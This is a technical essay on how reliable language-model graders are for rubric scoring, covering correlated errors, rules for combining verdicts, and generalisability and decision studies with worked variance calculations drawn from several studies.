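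For the English paper, the simulation could also use differences from markers who had marked both essays. The resulting totals were further from the senior marker's than those simulated for separate markers. Pinot de Moira presents this as empirical confirmation of the theory, but the simulation drew the separate markers' errors on the two essays independently, so the cancelling was built in rather than observed. The comparison shows what an exam board would gain if separate markers made independent errors.

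### Graders that lean the same way

Automated graders often err more in one direction than the other, so their errors don't centre on zero. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in the graders used to train models, reports that rubric graders fail mostly by marking unmet items as met. It cites a weak grader with 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives on science rubrics, measured against a panel of stronger models. If those are rates among unmet and met items respectively, a report that meets three of ten items would gain 7 × 0.198 − 3 × 0.044, or about 1.25 points, on average. On medical rubrics the grader's errors were more balanced, with 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives.

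On graded scales, automated graders can instead score too low. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on six of their seven sets with such scales, the classifier Jev and all three language models scored answers lower on average than people did. Dividing a rubric among these four graders would still give totals that were too low. Part of the gap may come from rating conventions the graders were not given, because they read rewritten rubrics while the human raters had each benchmark's own instructions. A convention missing from every prompt would still push every item's score in the same direction.

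### Mistakes that several graders share on one item

Grading errors can be correlated across graders or across items, and the two are easy to confuse. If three models all accept the number of people a study recruited when the experts want the number analysed, they share a mistake on one item, and a vote among them will not correct it. If one model misreads a table and wrongly marks both the sample size and the margin of error as missing, its errors are correlated across items. Only correlation across items enters the variance formula for a total score, but most research concerns mistakes that graders share on a single item.

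The evidence for shared mistakes is strong. The language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with about 50% expected from independent graders. The 50% figure already accounts for shared bias, because Rao and Callison-Burch based it on how often each model gave the same wrong score to other answers with the same item and human label. More expensive models from the same companies repeated 94.8% of the errors.

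Some of these may not be errors. On the sets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed with each other in 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. In those cases, the graders may be agreeing on a defensible reading that narrowly lost the human vote. This does not explain the other ten cases, on which the raters were unanimous.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, puts a number on what a panel loses. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority verdict of 100 people served as the reference. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth:

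9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The task was not rubric grading, and people also disagreed about many of the sentences, so graders may share fewer mistakes on clear-cut items. But correlated errors also cancel less when item scores are added into a total. If the errors on ten items have a correlation of 0.3, they cancel only as much as the errors on 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 2.7, independent items.

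Shared mistakes seem to be less of a problem when an item has a checkable answer. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five models with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. "Task quality" covered verifiable requirements, while the other two rubrics were more subjective. The first three columns give average correlations between pairs of raters:

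| Rubric | Two models | Two people | Model and person | Expected for model and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The last column is the square root of the product of the first two figures, which is the correlation to expect if models and people measured the same quality and differed only by random noise. The actual model–person correlation is lower by 0.15 for linguistic acceptability, 0.12 for hallucinations and 0.08 for task quality. Simply subtracting model–person from model–model agreement gives 0.11 for both hallucinations and task quality, which would hide the smaller shortfall for task quality. Only one rubric was verifiable, so the comparison needs to be repeated with others.

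Averaging more models did not remove the errors they share. On linguistic acceptability, the correlation with a human reference rose from about 0.25 for one model to 0.38 for the average of five. Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate that it would level off at about 0.40, however many similar models were added, while a single person reached 0.43. On task quality, averaging two models was enough to match a single person.

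An evaluator gains less from giving each item to a different model when the models make the same mistakes on an item. If model A grades the first item and model B would make nearly the same mistakes as A on the second, giving the second item to B instead of A leaves the correlation between the two items' errors nearly unchanged. Shared mistakes on one item do not by themselves make the total noisier, since every model could misread the sample size and still judge the data source correctly.

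### Errors correlated across items

Correlation between errors on different items matters more for the total, but there is much less evidence about it. The closest figures are Sunkavalli's measurements of halo in essay grading, which found a median correlation of 0.31 with joint scoring and 0.16 with separate calls. If errors on the ten research-report items had these correlations, the total's error would have a standard deviation of 2.22 points with joint scoring and 1.78 with separate calls. These estimates are rough because halo differs from error against expert labels, and the essays had five graded scores instead of ten yes/no verdicts.

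Agreement figures for single items don't show how much error there is in the total score. NCIEA's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) warns exam designers that raters can pass every item-level check while their inaccuracies accumulate in the total. The problem grows with the number of items that need a rater's judgement, which in most rubrics is every item.

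An evaluator with expert labels can measure the correlation directly. For ten equally weighted items:

average correlation ≈ (variance of the total's error ÷ sum of the item error variances − 1) ÷ 9

If the totals on the labelled reports had errors with a standard deviation of 1.8, the result would be (3.24 ÷ 1.30 − 1) ÷ 9, or 0.17. This calculation requires experts to label all ten items on the same reports. A test that uses a separate sample of reports for each item can estimate each grader's accuracy but not how the graders' errors combine.

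*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports a training experiment that isolates the effect of correlated errors. The researchers trained models on programming problems with three automatic tests each and deliberately corrupted the test results. In one version they flipped each result independently with probability p, and in another they flipped all of an answer's results together with the same probability. An answer that truly passes a share r of its tests has the same expected score either way, p + (1 − 2p)r.

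If a grader flips item verdicts with probability p = 0.1, a perfect ten-item report scores 9 on average, whether the items flip independently or all together. The standard deviation is 0.95 with independent flips but 3 with joint flips, because the report then scores 10 nine times out of ten and 0 the rest of the time. In training, the two kinds of flips lowered performance by similar amounts. Qwen3 8B's best result was 0.854 with independent flips and 0.864 with joint flips, compared with 0.900 without corruption, though each kind of corruption had only two runs. Training averages over many noisy scores, so it can tolerate errors that would make a single report's grade badly wrong.

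### Rules for combining verdicts

A weighted sum is the rule least sensitive to a single error, since one wrong verdict changes the score only by that item's weight. But very different reports can receive the same total. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) replaces the sum with a method from exam statistics. The method estimates how difficult each item is and how sharply the item separates good answers from poor ones, then finds the level of quality that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts. A small model trained with this estimate as its reward had an average score 1.7 points higher than one trained with the weighted sum, with one training run for each.

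The method has two weaknesses when used for evaluation. An essential item that nearly every answer meets, such as telling a bleeding patient to seek help, has little influence on the score. The method also assumes that verdicts are independent once quality is known. If a halo effect makes a grader's verdicts rise and fall together, the method will treat that correlation as evidence of quality.

Evaluators can mark indispensable requirements as critical items, and a report that fails one scores zero overall. Suppose "names the source of the data" is critical. A perfect report then has a 10% chance of scoring zero because of a single grader error. Its average score falls from 9.0 to 8.2, and the standard deviation rises from 0.95 to 2.9. A report that lacks only the data source should score zero, but there is a 20% chance that the grader passes the item anyway. A critical item therefore needs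 a much more accurate grader than an ordinary one.

A rubric can also form a tree, in which items combine into branches and branches into a total. OpenAI's PaperBench divides the replication of a research paper into subtasks this way. The ten research-report items might form three equally weighted branches, with two items on data, three on methods and five on conclusions. If each branch averages its items, an item's weight in the total is its share of the branch multiplied by the branch's share of the total. A data item then counts for 1.67 points and a conclusion item for 0.67. If errors are independent, the standard deviation rises only slightly, from 1.14 to 1.22. The effect is much larger if a branch earns its points only when all its items pass.

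Under an all-or-nothing rule, a report passes only if every item does. If there are ten items, each graded with a sensitivity of 0.90 and independent errors, a perfect report has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of passing. For 90% of perfect reports to pass, each grader would need a sensitivity of about 0.99.

The table compares the rules on two reports, one perfect and one lacking only the data source, assuming independent errors. Correct results are in brackets.

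| Rule | Perfect report | Report lacking only the data source |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9.0 on average (10) | 8.3 on average (9) |
| Sum with the data source as a critical item | 8.2 on average (10) | 1.8 on average (0) |
| Tree in which each branch needs all its items | 7.1 on average (10) | 5.0 on average (6.7) |
| All ten items required | 35% pass (all) | 8% pass (none) |

Correlated errors make a summed score noisier but make an all-or-nothing rule less harsh. If each of ten graders misses a met item 10% of the time, and they always do so on the same reports, 90% of perfect reports would pass, compared with 35% if their errors were independent. Requiring only eight of the ten items would raise the pass rate to 93% even with independent errors, but no single requirement would then be necessary to pass.

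Another option is to judge overall success separately instead of calculating it from the items. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* for agents that carry out tasks on websites. A weighted rubric scores how well the agent worked, and a separate yes/no verdict records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login wall can earn full marks for its work and still fail the task. The verdict can also be wrong, but errors on individual items no longer compound in it.

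### Dependent items and false credit

All these rules treat each verdict as meaningful by itself, which is not always true. Suppose a report copies its main estimate from the wrong table and then explains carefully what that estimate means for policy. A grader for "explains what the main estimate means" could correctly mark the item as met, even though the explanation is worthless to a reader. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "false credit" for points or penalties that count even though the condition that justifies them is absent.

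Their method, GEAR, has a model draw links between the items of each rubric before any grading. A prerequisite link says that one item deserves less credit if another fails. An activation link says that an item applies only in certain circumstances, as when a penalty for omitting a medical caveat should count only if the answer gives medical advice. GEAR then adjusts the grader's score p for a dependent item:

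adjusted score = p × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

Here q is the adjusted score of the item that the current item depends on, and λ is the share of credit the current item keeps if that other item fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation link. An item with several links has one bracket for each, and the brackets are multiplied together. The adjusted scores then go into an ordinary weighted sum.

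A simpler approach is to cancel the dependent item completely whenever its prerequisite fails, but this gives the verdict on the prerequisite too much influence on the total score. With the usual sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.80, a report that meets both items earns on average 0.90 of the dependent item's point under a plain sum, 0.81 under full cancellation and 0.83 under GEAR with a strong link. If the report meets only the dependent item, it earns 0.90, 0.18 and 0.32 respectively. If four items depend on one prerequisite, a single wrong verdict on that prerequisite can lower the total score by five points under full cancellation.

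Lv and colleagues compared the three rules as training rewards for Qwen2.5-7B and also measured how much improper credit each let through:

| | Plain weighted sum | Full cancellation | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper credit or penalty per broken link, as a share of the rubric's positive points | 0.0922 | 0 | 0.0032 |
| Legitimate credit kept | 100% | 19% | 27% |
| Legitimate credit kept, cases labelled by people | – | 23% | 65% |
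| Average score after training, three benchmarks | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |

Full cancellation removed all improper credit but trained a worse model than the plain sum, probably because it also removed so much legitimate credit. GEAR did best, although by the automatic measure it too removed most of the legitimate credit. The two measures of legitimate credit differ too much for either to give a precise estimate. The training gains show only that GEAR is useful as a reward. Lv and colleagues did not test whether GEAR's totals match experts' overall judgements of single answers, which an evaluator would need to know.

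The links can also be wrong. People who audited 180 of them judged 91.7% to be valid, but the audit could not count links the model had missed. Lv and colleagues got much of the benefit without the new formula. When they wrote the conditions into the wording of the dependent items and kept the plain sum, the average across two trained models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Someone writing a ten-item rubric can do this by hand, for example by changing the item to "reports the correct main estimate and explains what it means".

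Withholding credit can be the wrong response when one rubric item depends on another. Rosset and colleagues worry that one early mistake could lose an agent points on every later item, so they score later steps on their own merits. They also leave out items whose conditions never arose. If a user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has none, only the item that matches the shop's stock counts towards the possible points.

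Whether a good explanation of a wrong number should earn credit depends on what the score is for. It should if a developer wants to know whether the model can explain an estimate, but not if someone is deciding whether to rely on the report.

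## Finding the sources of error with a generalisability study

Expert labels show how often a grader is wrong, but not whether another model, prompt or run would have made the same mistakes. A generalisability study compares the verdicts of several graders on the same reports. It divides the variation in scores by source to show whether most of the error comes from some graders being stricter than others, from their disagreements about particular reports or from differences between runs. The study doesn't need expert labels, but without them it cannot detect a mistake that every grader makes.

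In *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, Brennan (2003) credits a 1972 book by Lee Cronbach and three colleagues with the first full account of the theory. Classical test theory puts all error into one term. Cronbach's group split that term using analysis of variance, a standard method for dividing variation among its sources.

### Facets and variance components

Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* illustrates the method with an imaginary writing test in which students answer several essay questions and raters score every answer. The students are the object of measurement, which means the investigator wants to tell them apart. The questions and the raters are facets, because the investigator would have accepted others in their place.

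The 100 research reports are the object of measurement, and the items, graders, prompt wordings and runs are possible facets. If the evaluator wants to rank the models that wrote the reports, the models become the object of measurement and the reports become another facet.

Two facets are crossed if every condition of one occurs with every condition of the other, for example when each rater scores the answers to all the questions. Raters are nested in questions if each question has its own raters, who score nothing else. A single model that grades all ten rubric items is crossed with the items, while ten different graders that each grade one item are nested in them.

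A generalisability study, or G study, collects scores and estimates a variance component for each source. Brennan's test has these components:

| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.25 | Some students write better than others |
| Questions | 0.06 | Some questions are harder |
| Raters | 0.02 | Some raters are more severe |
| Student × question | 0.15 | Some students do unusually well on particular questions |
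| Student × rater | 0.04 | Some raters favour particular students' writing |
| Question × rater | 0.00 | Some raters are severe on particular questions |
| Remainder | 0.12 | Combinations of all three, and chance |

These figures describe one rater's score for one answer. For a student's average over three questions and two raters, the investigator divides each component by the number of questions, raters or both that it involves. There are two kinds of error:

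relative error = 0.15 ÷ 3 + 0.04 ÷ 2 + 0.12 ÷ 6 = 0.09

absolute error = 0.09 + 0.06 ÷ 3 + 0.02 ÷ 2 + 0.00 ÷ 6 = 0.12

Relative error includes only what can change the order of the students. A hard question or a severe rater lowers everyone's score equally, so these count only towards absolute error. Each kind of error has its own coefficient:

generalisability coefficient = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74

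dependability coefficient = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.12) = 0.68

The generalisability coefficient is appropriate for ranking. The dependability coefficient is for scores judged against a fixed standard, for example when a report needs seven points to pass. The 0.25 in both coefficients is the variance of the universe scores. A student's universe score is the average the student would receive over all the questions and raters the investigator would accept, and it replaces the true score of classical theory.

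### Fixed and random facets

A facet is random if its conditions stand for a larger set, and fixed if every repetition of the measurement would use the same ones. If Brennan's investigator always intends to use the same three questions, a student's unusual strength on one of them no longer counts as error. The student × question variance of 0.05 moves from the error to the universe scores, and the two coefficients rise to 0.88 and 0.86 on the same data. The scores then support conclusions only about those three questions.

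Huebner, Skar and Huang faced this choice in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* with 419 texts by Norwegian primary-school pupils. Two trained raters scored every text on eight scales, such as vocabulary and punctuation. Dependability was 0.89 when the scales were treated as a sample of many possible scales, and 0.95 when they were fixed, meaning treated as the only ones of interest. The researchers warn against fixing a facet just to get a higher figure.

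A rubric is normally a fixed facet, because the next evaluation will use the same ten items. An evaluator who always uses the same model and prompt could call the grader fixed too, but then its quirks become part of what the score measures. Brennan points out that if every facet is fixed, there is no error by definition. A rubric, model and prompt that never change, with settings that always produce the same verdict, would have perfect reliability even if the verdicts were bad. Treating graders as random is more useful, because the study can then test whether another grader that the evaluator would have accepted gives similar scores.

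### What one grader per item conceals

Suppose each rubric item has its own graders. The verdict on one report and one item is then the sum of six parts:

verdict = overall average + report + item + grader within item + report × item + report × grader within item

The report part is the report's general quality, and the item part is how easy the item is. "Grader within item" is a grader's severity on its own item. "Report × item" means that a report does better or worse on an item than its general quality suggests. The last part is a grader's tendency to misjudge particular reports, together with any variation between runs. Writing p for reports, i for items and r:i for graders within items, the variance of a single verdict is:

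σ²(p) + σ²(i) + σ²(r:i) + σ²(pi) + σ²(pr:i)

If each item has only one grader, the data cannot separate σ²(i) from σ²(r:i). Suppose the grader for "states the sample size" marks the item as met in 60 of the 100 reports. Perhaps 60 reports meet the item, or perhaps 70 do and the grader is too severe. The data also cannot separate σ²(pi) from σ²(pr:i). If an otherwise excellent report fails the item, either it lacks a sample size or the grader missed it. Adding reports or runs will not separate these components, because the same grader scores the item every time.

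In *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, Brennan (2017) uses the term "the problem of one" for designs that include only a single condition of a facet. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a course from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, warns that reliability figures from such designs will be biased.

The bias depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. If the items and their graders are both random samples, report × item and report × grader variation are both error, so the ranking coefficient is correct even though no one can separate the two. If the rubric is fixed, report × item variation reflects real differences between reports but report × grader variation is still error, so the evaluator has to separate them.

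Using one grader for the whole rubric causes a different confusion, because the grader's preferences for particular reports merge with the quality of the reports. In Brennan's writing test, an investigator with one rater and three questions would calculate:

apparent coefficient = (0.25 + 0.04) ÷ (0.25 + 0.04 + (0.15 + 0.12) ÷ 3) = 0.76

The coefficient for generalising to other raters is lower, because the 0.04 belongs with the error:

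actual coefficient = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04 + (0.15 + 0.12) ÷ 3) = 0.66

The rater's severity does not show up at all, since it shifts every score by the same amount.

### Adding a second grader

An evaluator can solve the problem by having at least two graders score each item on some of the reports. The second grader has to be one the evaluator would have accepted for the job, such as another capable model with its own prompt. Running the first grader again shows only how much its verdicts vary between runs.

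Suppose two graders score "states the sample size" in 30 randomly chosen reports:

| | Second grader: met | Second grader: unmet |
|---|---|---|
| First grader: met | 17 | 4 |
| First grader: unmet | 1 | 8 |

Count "met" as 1 and "unmet" as 0, and subtract the second grader's verdict from the first's. The difference is 1 for four reports, −1 for one report and 0 for the other 25, so its mean is 0.10 and its variance is 0.162. The components for this item are:

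report × grader = 0.162 ÷ 2 = 0.081

severity = (0.10² − 0.162 ÷ 30) ÷ 2 = 0.002

variation that both graders detect = covariance of their verdicts = 0.152

About 65% of the relevant variation in one grader's verdicts, 0.152 ÷ (0.152 + 0.081), is therefore common to both graders. Nearly all the rest comes from disagreements about particular reports rather than a general difference in severity. With a single grader, the evaluator could have measured only the total variation and could not have separated it into these parts.

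Software can fit all the items at once. NCME's course does this for ten people and three items with four raters each, using the function lmer in the statistical language R. With one row of data per verdict, and a different label for every grader, the model for the research reports is:

`verdict ~ 1 + (1|report) + (1|item) + (1|item:grader) + (1|report:item)`

Each term in brackets specifies one variance component, and the residual contains report × grader variation and chance. If the graders also score each item more than once, adding `(1|report:item:grader)` separates errors that a grader makes consistently on a report from errors that it makes in a single run.

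The number of graders can vary between reports. UK exam boards double-mark only a sample of answers, with different candidates and different pairs of examiners for each question. Bimpeh, Pointer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating human scoring using generalizability theory*, estimate the components from such data separately for each question, allowing for the missing marks. The tutorial *Unbalanced and Missing Data Generalizability Analyses* explains an older method that needs only counts and sums, so an evaluator can check the software's results by hand.

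Brennan recommends crossing all the facets in a G study if possible. For the research reports, this means both graders score all ten items on the 30 reports, which takes 600 separate calls. The evaluator can then estimate how the rubric would work with one shared grader or with a different grader for each item. If graders were nested in items, the evaluator could not predict the results for a shared grader, because no grader would score more than one item.

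In the writing test, Brennan uses the crossed results to predict what would happen if each question had its own two raters. The number of ratings stays the same, but the generalisability coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.76 because six raters share the work, and each one's preferences affect only a third of the score.

### Reliability of a fixed rubric

The single model above assumes that every item has the same amount of error. Multivariate generalisability theory drops this assumption by giving each item of a fixed rubric its own variances and each pair of items its own covariances. There is one set for the universe scores, which this theory treats as the true scores, and another for the errors. If item i has weight wᵢ, tᵢⱼ is the covariance of the true scores on items i and j, and eᵢⱼ is the covariance of their errors, then:

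true variance of the total = Σ wᵢwⱼtᵢⱼ

error variance of the total = Σ wᵢwⱼeᵢⱼ

Both sums run over every pair of items i and j, including i = j, where the covariance is the item's variance. The reliability of the weighted total is the true variance divided by the sum of the true and error variances.

Take three items with weights of ⅓. Each has a true variance of 0.10 and an error variance of 0.06, and every pair has a true covariance of 0.05. The total's true variance is:

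(3 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05) ÷ 9 = 0.067

If separate graders make independent errors, the error covariances are zero. If one shared grader carries its impression of a report from item to item, suppose that each pair of errors has a covariance of 0.03. The error variances are then:

separate graders: 3 × 0.06 ÷ 9 = 0.020

shared grader: (3 × 0.06 + 6 × 0.03) ÷ 9 = 0.040

| | Separate graders | Shared grader |
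|---|---|---|
| True variance of the total | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Error variance of the total | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Reliability of the total | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Cronbach's alpha | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The shared grader is equally accurate on each item, but its total is less reliable. Separate calls to one model would probably give results between those in the two columns, since they weaken the halo effect without removing it.

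Cronbach's alpha points the other way. For three items, it is:

alpha = 1.5 × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the summed score)

The observed variance of each item is 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16, so the item variances add up to 0.48 in both cases. The variance of the summed score also includes the covariances, so it is 0.48 + 6 × 0.05 = 0.78 with separate graders and 0.48 + 6 × 0.08 = 0.96 with the shared grader. Alpha is therefore 0.58 with separate graders and 0.75 with the shared grader.

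Alpha is wrong here for two reasons. It counts everything that items have in common as real, so the shared grader's correlated errors raise it when they should lower it. It also counts whatever is unique to an item as error, although with a fixed rubric some of that is a real difference between reports. Alpha is too low with separate graders, where only the second problem matters, and too high with the shared grader, where the first outweighs the second. If the error covariance were 0.017, the two problems would cancel and alpha would be correct. An evaluator who used alpha to choose between the two arrangements would pick the worse one. The drop in alpha when Black and Curcin's examiners marked by question may have had the same cause.

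The evaluator can estimate the error covariance from the 30 reports that two graders scored in full. If the two graders' errors are unrelated, the covariance between the first grader's verdicts on one item and the second grader's verdicts on another is the true covariance, 0.05 in the example. A single grader's verdicts on the two items have a covariance of 0.08, so the error covariance is the difference, 0.03. The covariance between the two graders' verdicts on the same item gives that item's true variance, 0.10.

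Small error covariances add up over a longer rubric. In Huebner and colleagues' study, the same two raters scored all eight scales, and the correlations between their errors on different scales ranged from 0.02 to 0.32 and averaged about 0.17. Because eight scales form 28 pairs, including the published covariances raises the total's error variance from 0.023 to 0.053 and lowers the generalisability coefficient from 0.96 to 0.92, assuming equal weights and one rater. The scores remain reliable because the pupils differed so much in their writing.

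### Results for language models

The most detailed G study of language-model graders is Sunkavalli's. It used 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which has totals from 0 to 1,000. Twelve models from four companies scored every essay three times, so essays, graders and runs were fully crossed. The total scores had these components:

| Source | Share of variation |
|---|---|
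| Essays answering the same question | 56.7% |
| Essay questions | 3.5% |
| Graders (severity) | 16.7% |
| Grader × question | 1.0% |
| Grader × essay | 14.3% |
| Runs | 7.8% |

If differences between the essay questions count as real rather than as error, one run of one randomly chosen grader has a generalisability coefficient of 0.72 and a dependability coefficient of 0.60. The dependability coefficient is lower because the graders differ in severity. On average, the most lenient model scored essays 30 points above the human reference, and the most severe scored them 189 points below it. Correlations with the human scores did not show this difference in severity, since they were between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve models.

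The models also varied far more in severity than trained people did. On four sets of English essays, the two human raters differed by about 1% of the score range. The standard deviation of severity among the models was 8 to 15 times the standard deviation implied by that difference.

Variation between runs was the smallest of the three main sources of error, and part of it came from the temperature setting. Sunkavalli ran the models at 0.7, which makes their choice of words partly random. At zero, the run variance fell by between 38% and 100%, depending on the model, but no model's average score moved by more than 9 points.

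Repeated runs of one grader can therefore give a misleadingly high coefficient. Sunkavalli calculated one for each model by comparing the variation between essays with the variation between that model's runs. Nine of the twelve models reached 0.80 with one run, and the other three reached it with two. Because each coefficient uses runs from only one model, it leaves out differences in severity between graders and grader × essay disagreement, which together account for 31% of the variation.

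The percentages apply to these essays and graders. Sunkavalli selected essays according to their human scores, so a different selection could change the share of variation that comes from essays. Eleven of the twelve graders came from just three companies, and several were successive versions of the same model. The components also describe total scores from a single call that covered all five parts of the rubric, so they do not show how much error would come from using a different grader for each part.

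Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, compared models with people. Thirty US college students of Chinese each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained people and seven models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. The table gives the main components of the overall scores:

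| Source | People, stories | People, emails | Models, stories | Models, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.286 | 0.504 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| General severity | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.036 | 0.000 |
| Severity on a particular task | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.070 | 0.188 |
| Student × task | 0.093 | 0.297 | 0.130 | 0.433 |
| Student × grader | 0.059 | 0.054 | 0.094 | 0.021 |
| Remainder | 0.068 | 0.088 | 0.311 | 0.396 |

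Song and colleagues conclude that the models differed from one another less than the people did in severity, but more in how they ranked the students. The conclusion about severity holds only for averages over many tasks, because a model that was strict on one task could be lenient on the next. On any one task, severity varied more among the models (total variance 0.106 for stories and 0.188 for emails) than among the people (0.091 and 0.100). The single-task figures are the relevant ones for someone who plans to give each item to a different model.

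The models' disagreements about individual students were the larger problem. If each task had its own grader, the last two rows of the table would combine into a single error term of about 0.41 for the models and 0.13 for the human graders. With two graders and two tasks of each kind, the generalisability coefficient was 0.71 for the models and 0.81 for the humans. Current models might do better, and mixing weak and strong models in one panel probably increased the disagreement.

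The study also shows why agreement between graders can overstate the reliability of a score. The expected correlation between two people's scores for the same email was 0.85. But when one person's score on one email was used to measure how well the student writes such emails in general, the coefficient was only 0.54. For the models, the figures were 0.65 and 0.29. The lower figures count a student's luck with a particular email as error. A fixed rubric avoids this problem for items, but an evaluator who ranks models by their reports still faces it, because a model may do unusually well on the questions in the test.

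Replacing one of three model graders with a person made the scores more reliable. For emails, however, one person and two models produced less reliable scores than one person and one model, because a simple average gave the two models two-thirds of the weight.

### How far to trust the components

Estimates of the variance in grader severity are very imprecise when there are only a few graders. If severities are normally distributed and there are enough reports to measure each grader's average accurately, the 95% interval for the variance with 12 graders runs from about half the estimate to three times the estimate. With two graders, it runs from a fifth of the estimate to 1,000 times the estimate. If graders are nested in items, with a different pair scoring each of ten rubric items, the ten pairs provide ten separate comparisons. The interval is then about as narrow as with 12 graders,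 assuming that severity varies by a similar amount on every item.

Song and colleagues' results show this imprecision. They estimated that the variance in the models' severity was zero for emails, but that severity on emails had a covariance of 0.058 with severity on stories. These estimates cannot both be correct, because a quantity with zero variance has zero covariance with everything else. Variance estimates can also come out negative by chance, and Song and colleagues, like most researchers, replaced negative estimates with zero.

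With yes/no verdicts, the share of variation that two graders have in common falls, as kappa does, when nearly every report meets an item, even if the graders are just as accurate. Variance components from items of very different difficulty are therefore not directly comparable.

Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook describes an alternative: modelling the log-odds of each verdict (the logarithm of the chance of "met" divided by the chance of "unmet"). This puts easy and hard items on a common scale, but the resulting components do not directly give the reliability of a total that adds up points. The ordinary components are still suitable for that purpose because they do not require normally distributed scores.

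The most serious limit of a G study is that it counts anything the graders share as a real difference between reports. Grader B, from the first section, marked an item as met whenever the methods section contained a number. Two graders that followed this rule would agree on every report, and their generalisability coefficient would be 1.

The ENEM results may include some of this shared error. Sunkavalli's components imply that the scores of two graders, each averaged over three runs, correlate at about 0.77, but the graders' correlations with the human scores were only about 0.5. Noise in the human scores could explain the whole gap only if those scores had a reliability of about 0.35. That is possible, because the scores came from practice websites that give no details about their markers. But the models may also share preferences that people lack, and a G study of the models alone cannot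 distinguish between these explanations. The evaluator can check by adding expert verdicts on the same reports, provided that at least two experts score each report so that their inconsistency can be measured too.

### Many-facet Rasch models

A many-facet Rasch model uses the same kind of data to estimate the severity of each grader, not just how much severity varies. For yes/no items, the model is:

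log-odds of "met" = quality of the report − difficulty of the item − severity of the grader

In a Rasch model, if a report has a quality of 2, the item a difficulty of 0.5 and the grader a severity of 0.5, the log-odds of "met" is 1 and the probability is 73%. A difficulty of 1 and a severity of 0 would give the same result, so a Rasch model cannot separate item difficulty from grader severity either if each item has only one grader.

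The model is most useful when graders have scored different reports, because it can adjust for some graders having received harder work. The graders must still have enough reports in common to be compared. Like Yazdani and colleagues' scoring method, the model also assumes no halo effect. Sunkavalli found clear signs of one, with fit statistics between 0.11 and 0.78, where values near 1 would indicate a good fit. Sunkavalli therefore used the model only as a summary and checked it against the graders' simple averages, which ranked them in the same order of severity. Exam boards can rarely make this check because they cannot ask every examiner to mark every script. It is affordable with automated graders, since the whole ENEM and English study took 110,571 model calls and cost about $460.

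## Choosing how many items, graders and repeat runs to use

A decision study, or D study, uses the variance components from a generalisability study to predict how reliable scores would be under untried designs. The evaluator can then compare how much extra tasks, graders or runs would improve reliability before paying for any of them. Tasks here are the questions the evaluated model has to answer, such as requests for research reports, not the rubric items.

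### The steps of a D study

1. Decide what the scores should tell apart, such as single reports or the models that wrote them, and which facets to treat as random.
2. Take the variance component for each source of error from the G study.
3. Divide each component by the planned number of conditions it involves. Disagreement between graders about particular reports is divided by the number of graders, and run-to-run variation by graders × runs.
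4. Add up the results and calculate the coefficient.
5. Repeat the calculation for other designs that cost the same.
6. Run the best design on new data and compare the result with the prediction.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through most of these steps on simulated data. Kishore generated the scores from chosen variance components, so they illustrate the method but provide no evidence about real models. In the imagined study, 120 learners of English each write to a professor asking for more time. Three models score every request for appropriateness from 0 to 5, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each, which makes 7,200 scores. These components affect the ranking of the requests:

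| Source | Variance | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Requests (real differences) | 1.089 | – |
| Request × prompt | 0.052 | Prompts |
| Request × model | 0.154 | Models |
| Request × prompt × model | 0.072 | Prompts × models |
| Runs and remainder | 0.108 | Prompts × models × runs |

With one prompt, one model and one run, the error is the sum of the last four rows, 0.386, and the generalisability coefficient is 1.089 ÷ (1.089 + 0.386) = 0.74. With two prompts and two models, the calculation is:

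error = 0.052 ÷ 2 + 0.154 ÷ 2 + 0.072 ÷ 4 + 0.108 ÷ 4 = 0.148

coefficient = 1.089 ÷ (1.089 + 0.148) = 0.88

| Design | Calls per request | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one model, one run | 1 | 0.74 |
| One prompt, one model, five runs | 5 | 0.78 |
| Four prompts, one model | 4 | 0.84 |
| Two prompts, two models | 4 | 0.88 |
| Four prompts, three models | 12 | 0.93 |
| Four prompts, three models, five runs | 60 | 0.94 |

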